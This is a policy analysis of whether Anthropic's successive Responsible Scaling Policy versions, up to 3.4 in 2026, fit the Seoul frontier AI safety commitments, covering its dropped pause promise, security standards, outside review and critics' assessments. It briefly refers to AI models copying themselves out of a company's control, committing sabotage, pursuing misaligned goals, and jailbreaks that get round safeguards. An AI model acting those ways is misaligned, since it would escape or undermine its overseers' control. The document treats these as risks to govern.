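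Another commenter replied that the new standard was more specific about what mattered most, namely whom to defend against and how to check that the defences worked. The critic came to agree, reasoning that committing to particular measures in advance would waste resources because nobody yet knew which would turn out best. The critic now thought it was better to commit to a goal, but said a strong commitment of that type would require outside auditing.

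This is the best reply to SaferAI, but it answers only part of the criticism. A promise to reach a goal can bind a company as tightly as a promise to adopt a specific security measure, if someone outside the company can check whether it has reached the goal. Nobody had that role under the October policy, because the yearly outside review covered only procedure. Anthropic may well have been right that fixed rules would become outdated, but outsiders would still have to take more on trust, as SaferAI said.

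Stein-Perlman made a similar point with his "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who is sceptical of catastrophic risks from AI. The test asks whether a policy would still be good enough if other companies adopted it, including ones whose leaders didn't take the dangers seriously. He thought Anthropic's would fail because so much depended on a decision by the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The test is demanding for a single company's policy, but it suits the Seoul commitments because sixteen organisations with very different views of the risk had signed the same text, and Anthropic hoped others would take inspiration from its framework when writing theirs.

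Stein-Perlman did like the revision's non-binding safeguard plans, found a six-month gap between full tests acceptable for the time being, and thought the idea behind footnote 18 was fine. But if Anthropic ever used the footnote, he wanted it to go further and tell the public plainly how large a risk it was taking, perhaps with an estimate of expected deaths. He also noticed that the company had narrowed its aim from "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's control, to security against human thieves.

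Another complaint in the thread concerned a promise that Anthropic seems to have dropped. In the first RSP, it had said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after a forthcoming report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND published the report in late May 2024, just after the Seoul summit, but according to the critic of the security standard, Anthropic's list never appeared. This was probably not a breach, because Paragraph VI commits a company to the pledge and not to every sentence of its own policy, but it is a reason to read such promises with some caution.

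SaferAI and the forum critics compared the October policy with the first RSP or with an ideal one. A company can weaken its policy without breaking the Seoul commitments if the weaker version still does what the eight paragraphs require. The first RSP went beyond those requirements in places, such as its numerical test for self-copying. Even if SaferAI was right about every change, Anthropic could still have met the Paris deadline.

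### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks a panel of reviewers to grade leading AI companies on American academic scales. Anthropic came first, with an overall grade of C+, in the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which appeared five months after the Paris deadline. It had the same rank and grade in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July 2026.

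| Edition | Companies graded | Anthropic overall | Anthropic's safety framework | OpenAI's | Google DeepMind's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | C | C | D+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | C |

The overall grade is weak evidence of how well a company kept the Seoul commitments. Only four of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition concern safety frameworks, and the rest cover matters such as current harms, company governance and information sharing. Some of the graded companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the pledge. The reviewers' comments can be more relevant than their grades. In July 2025 one reviewer warned that the leading companies usually didn't explain how a safety test related to the risk it was supposed to measure. That is a weakness in the kind of assessment that paragraph I of the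 commitments calls for, even when a company runs its tests on time.

The framework grade is closer to the subject of the pledge, and Anthropic's rose from a C to a B- in a year. Yet in the edition that gave the B-, the Future of Life Institute wrote that even the leaders in safety were "retreating from prior commitments". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers were referring to earlier promises to pause development if the companies' systems approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed those promises, which the panel called "moving the goalposts".

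A promise to pause is the part of a framework closest to paragraph IV, so it matters most to the pledge. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose even though the reviewers thought the company had weakened this promise. A policy can improve in other respects and score better on average, so we can't conclude from a rising grade that Anthropic was still keeping the pledge.

The Midas Project's B- can't show it either, because the grade dates from February 2025 and Anthropic has rewritten the policy since. METR's *Published company policies* lists seven later versions, up to version 3.4.

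## Whether later versions of the policy still fit the commitments

The Paris deadline applied only to publishing a framework. Under paragraph VI, a company also promises to adhere to the first five paragraphs, and the text gives no end date. Each revision of the RSP could therefore bring Anthropic closer to meeting the commitments or further from it. The 2025 revisions changed particular thresholds and safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its general promise to pause when safeguards weren't ready, the part that had matched paragraph IV.

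### The revisions of 2025

In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a second weapons threshold. A model would reach it if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. A model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher would need ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model that dramatically sped up AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states.

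The revised policy came closer to paragraph II of the commitments because Anthropic now stated when ASL-3 would no longer be enough. Anthropic still hadn't worked out what ASL-4 would involve, and promised only to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. It also dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that thresholds don't group neatly into levels. The commitments don't require companies to plan that far ahead.

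Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security rules. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to guard against. It now excluded every insider who has access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process model weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round its safeguards) than through theft. The point about likelihood is fair, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model.

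The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to its models that same month. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, later wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant, and that stopping technical employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic seems to have lowered the written standard to one it could meet. The preamble to the Seoul commitments lists protection against insiders among its best practices, so the change made the policy fit the commitments less closely. But Anthropic kept controls against other insiders and gave its reasons in the changelog, so it is hard to call the change a breach.

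### What Anthropic promises in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It sets out both for four kinds of model:

| What the model can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams aren't significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
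| Help expert teams to make new weapons with the potential for far worse damage than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
| Carry out sabotage in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe likelier |
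| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete projects on security, monitoring, alignment and red-teaming | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the AI's own goals |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the first kind of model, but says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of the most advanced kind. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but changed its obligation to add stronger ones. Security against states used to be required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress, and is now a recommendation.

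Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. They also point out that the policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations without explanation.

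In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a less careful company is close behind or ahead. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those in the last row of the table. Anthropic would not have to delay anything solely because a model helped experts design new biological weapons.

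Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap for progress on safeguards. The Roadmap is a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. The goals aren't binding, though Anthropic will try not to weaken one simply because it can't reach it. The Roadmap page includes a log of what happened to each goal. For example, Anthropic finished an internal report on data retention in March 2026 and had six weeks to either set a further goal or announce that it wouldn't. In May it announced that it wouldn't, because it was already working on a larger project on the subject. Outsiders can follow a decision like this, but afterwards they have no commitment they can hold the company to.

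Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the situations in the appendix. Anthropic described that version's changes as mostly clarifications, and a promise to consider pausing does leave it free to decide either way. In version 3.3, it redefined the threshold for new weapons as the point where a model can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

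Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, redefines the research threshold that determines when the promises to delay apply. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. It won't count AI tools keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, even if the tools are making a dramatic difference. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define.

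### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had been harder than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

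The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also thought that if it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

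Karnofsky was blunter about what the old policy would have required. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure those models against states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He also thought the prospect of a pause distorted the company's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do Anthropic great damage, which created enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He had felt this pressure himself, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

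This is a good argument against letting a company decide when it must keep a promise that is hard to keep. But another response would be to keep the promise and let someone else decide when it applies. Karnofsky also objects that a pause by one company would do little good, since some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. He doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this, and he would rather the companies admitted that.

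Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, although their first reaction was negative. They say a company that can't build the safeguards in time can pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why, and they prefer the last. They note that the old promise was always conditional, because a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. But they also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause might have persuaded others to act.

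Critics fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was firmer than it was, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the complaint more sharply, arguing that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

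Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Some evidence suggests that commitments were already fragile. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of companies setting aside promises that conflict with releasing a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 after putting it in a risk category that, according to the Midas Project, should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic rewrote its policy that same month, so the release suggests a wider problem rather than companies copying Anthropic.

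### Version 3.0 against paragraph IV

The argument over version 3.0 has been about Anthropic's own earlier promises. Williams and Freund don't discuss the Seoul commitments, and nobody seems to have argued publicly that the new policy fits or breaks them. The comparison here is therefore an interpretation of the two texts.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could replace a leading weapons scientist, and the company can't make a strong argument that well-resourced attackers would fail to misuse or steal it. A competitor is about to release a similar model with weaker protections.

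- Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed ASL-4 safeguards before going ahead, unless it used the escape clause to lower them.
- Under version 3.4, it would apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, publish its view of the risk, and explain why the benefits justified continuing. If the competitor's model played a major part in that reasoning, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve. Anthropic could then release the model.
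- Under paragraph IV, if the remaining risk was above the threshold for intolerable risk, Anthropic could neither release the model nor go on developing it.

Outside the two situations in the appendix, Anthropic names no level of risk, absolute or added, that it would refuse to exceed. This weakens one possible reply, which is that the Seoul text lets Anthropic choose its own threshold and that it would tolerate the model because the added danger was small. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems. Paragraph IV requires a company to set the limit first and then stay within it, but in version 3.0 Anthropic weighs risks against benefits as each decision comes up.

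Whether this conflicts with the pledge depends on how one reads the preamble's clause on evolving approaches. Read broadly, the clause lets a company drop even the promise in paragraph IV if it publicly explains why, and Anthropic published its reasons on the day the policy changed. A narrower reading allows only methods to evolve, so the promise would still stand.

The narrow reading is more convincing. The preamble allows for change because the science is still developing. Of Anthropic's reasons, the difficulty of testing for biological risk is scientific, but competition and an unhelpful political climate are not. Paragraph IV also expressly covers extreme cases, and the promise would mean very little if a company could withdraw it as those cases came closer. Finally, Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention Seoul, and someone who had read only the pledge would have no reason to think that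 anything had changed.

Anthropic's main argument, that one company can't sensibly promise to stop by itself, is also awkward because Anthropic made that promise in Seoul together with fifteen others. The joint pledge had no enforcement, and several signatories missed the Paris deadline, so Anthropic had reason to doubt that the rest would stop. That would be a reason to tell the other signatories and the two host governments that it no longer accepted paragraph IV as written.

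Anthropic continues to cite the Seoul commitments. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the RSP kept the sentence saying that the policy "helps satisfy" them. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 don't mention them, and the changelog doesn't explain the omission. The omission may mean little, because the reference to the White House commitments disappeared as well. Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments beside the RSP on its Transparency Hub in July 2026, as it had in the hub's November 2024 and August 2025 versions.

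The wording around that link has changed less than the policy. Anthropic had removed the hub's remark about "intolerable levels of risk" by August 2025, while the promise to pause was still in force, so the 2026 rewrite can't be the reason for the removal. The July 2026 page still describes thresholds that "map to required" security and deployment measures. That is accurate for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic has promised to maintain, but misleading for the stronger measures, which it now only recommends.

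On the better reading of the pledge, the text of version 3.0 falls short of paragraph IV. That doesn't mean Anthropic has built or released a model that it had committed not to build or release. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that, in his opinion, the company had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system.

### More openness about risk

Anthropic's new policy fits paragraphs VII and VIII, on transparency and the role of outsiders, better than the old one did. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the company relies on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must compare its safeguards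 with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation.

Including internal models fixes a weakness in the October 2024 policy, which might have left the public knowing nothing about them. Anthropic must now publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

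Version 2.2 of the policy still included Anthropic's promise to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection, but versions 3.0 and 3.4 do not. In paragraph VII, companies commit to sharing withheld information with governments only "as appropriate", so dropping the promise is probably allowed.

External review is the more important gain, because the yearly outside check under the old policy covered only procedure. The new reviewers see a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their opinion of its reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions in the public version. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their incentives should favour candour. But Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In February 2026, Anthropic said none of its models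 required a review yet, though it was running pilots.

Williams and Freund objected that this left Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. Anthropic partly addressed the objection in version 3.2, in April. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand a review and must approve the reviewers, although a review it requests may be private. In version 3.4, Anthropic also agreed to disclose each redaction in the public report, but it narrowed the group entitled to see the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

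In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. This is a substantial step, since two years earlier, in the debate over the October 2024 policy, placing a METR observer inside a company was only a proposal. The public is now more likely to find out if Anthropic accepts a high risk. But the arrangement doesn't let METR stop a release, and paragraph IV still applies to a company that is open about a risk under paragraph VII.

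### What the law now covers

The RSP is no longer Anthropic's only safety framework. In December 2025 the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and other regulations. According to the Transparency Hub, this framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It has tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area, and it explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

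Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments beside both documents, so it is reasonable to judge the two documents together. Judged that way, they still cover the risks that Anthropic removed from the RSP in version 3.0. Cyberattacks, which had no threshold in the October 2024 policy, now have a tiered assessment. Anthropic has probably moved closer to the pledge since the Paris deadline on the range of risks that paragraph II should cover.

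The law has also taken over part of what the signatories promised voluntarily. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have similar aims. A company covered by these rules can't simply withdraw its framework. But in February 2026, Karnofsky didn't think lawmakers had come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. The law was therefore least likely to replace the part of the pledge that Anthropic has weakened.

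Williams and Freund argued that if the real obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has since proposed that governments should have the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove much of the company's reason for not promising to stop.
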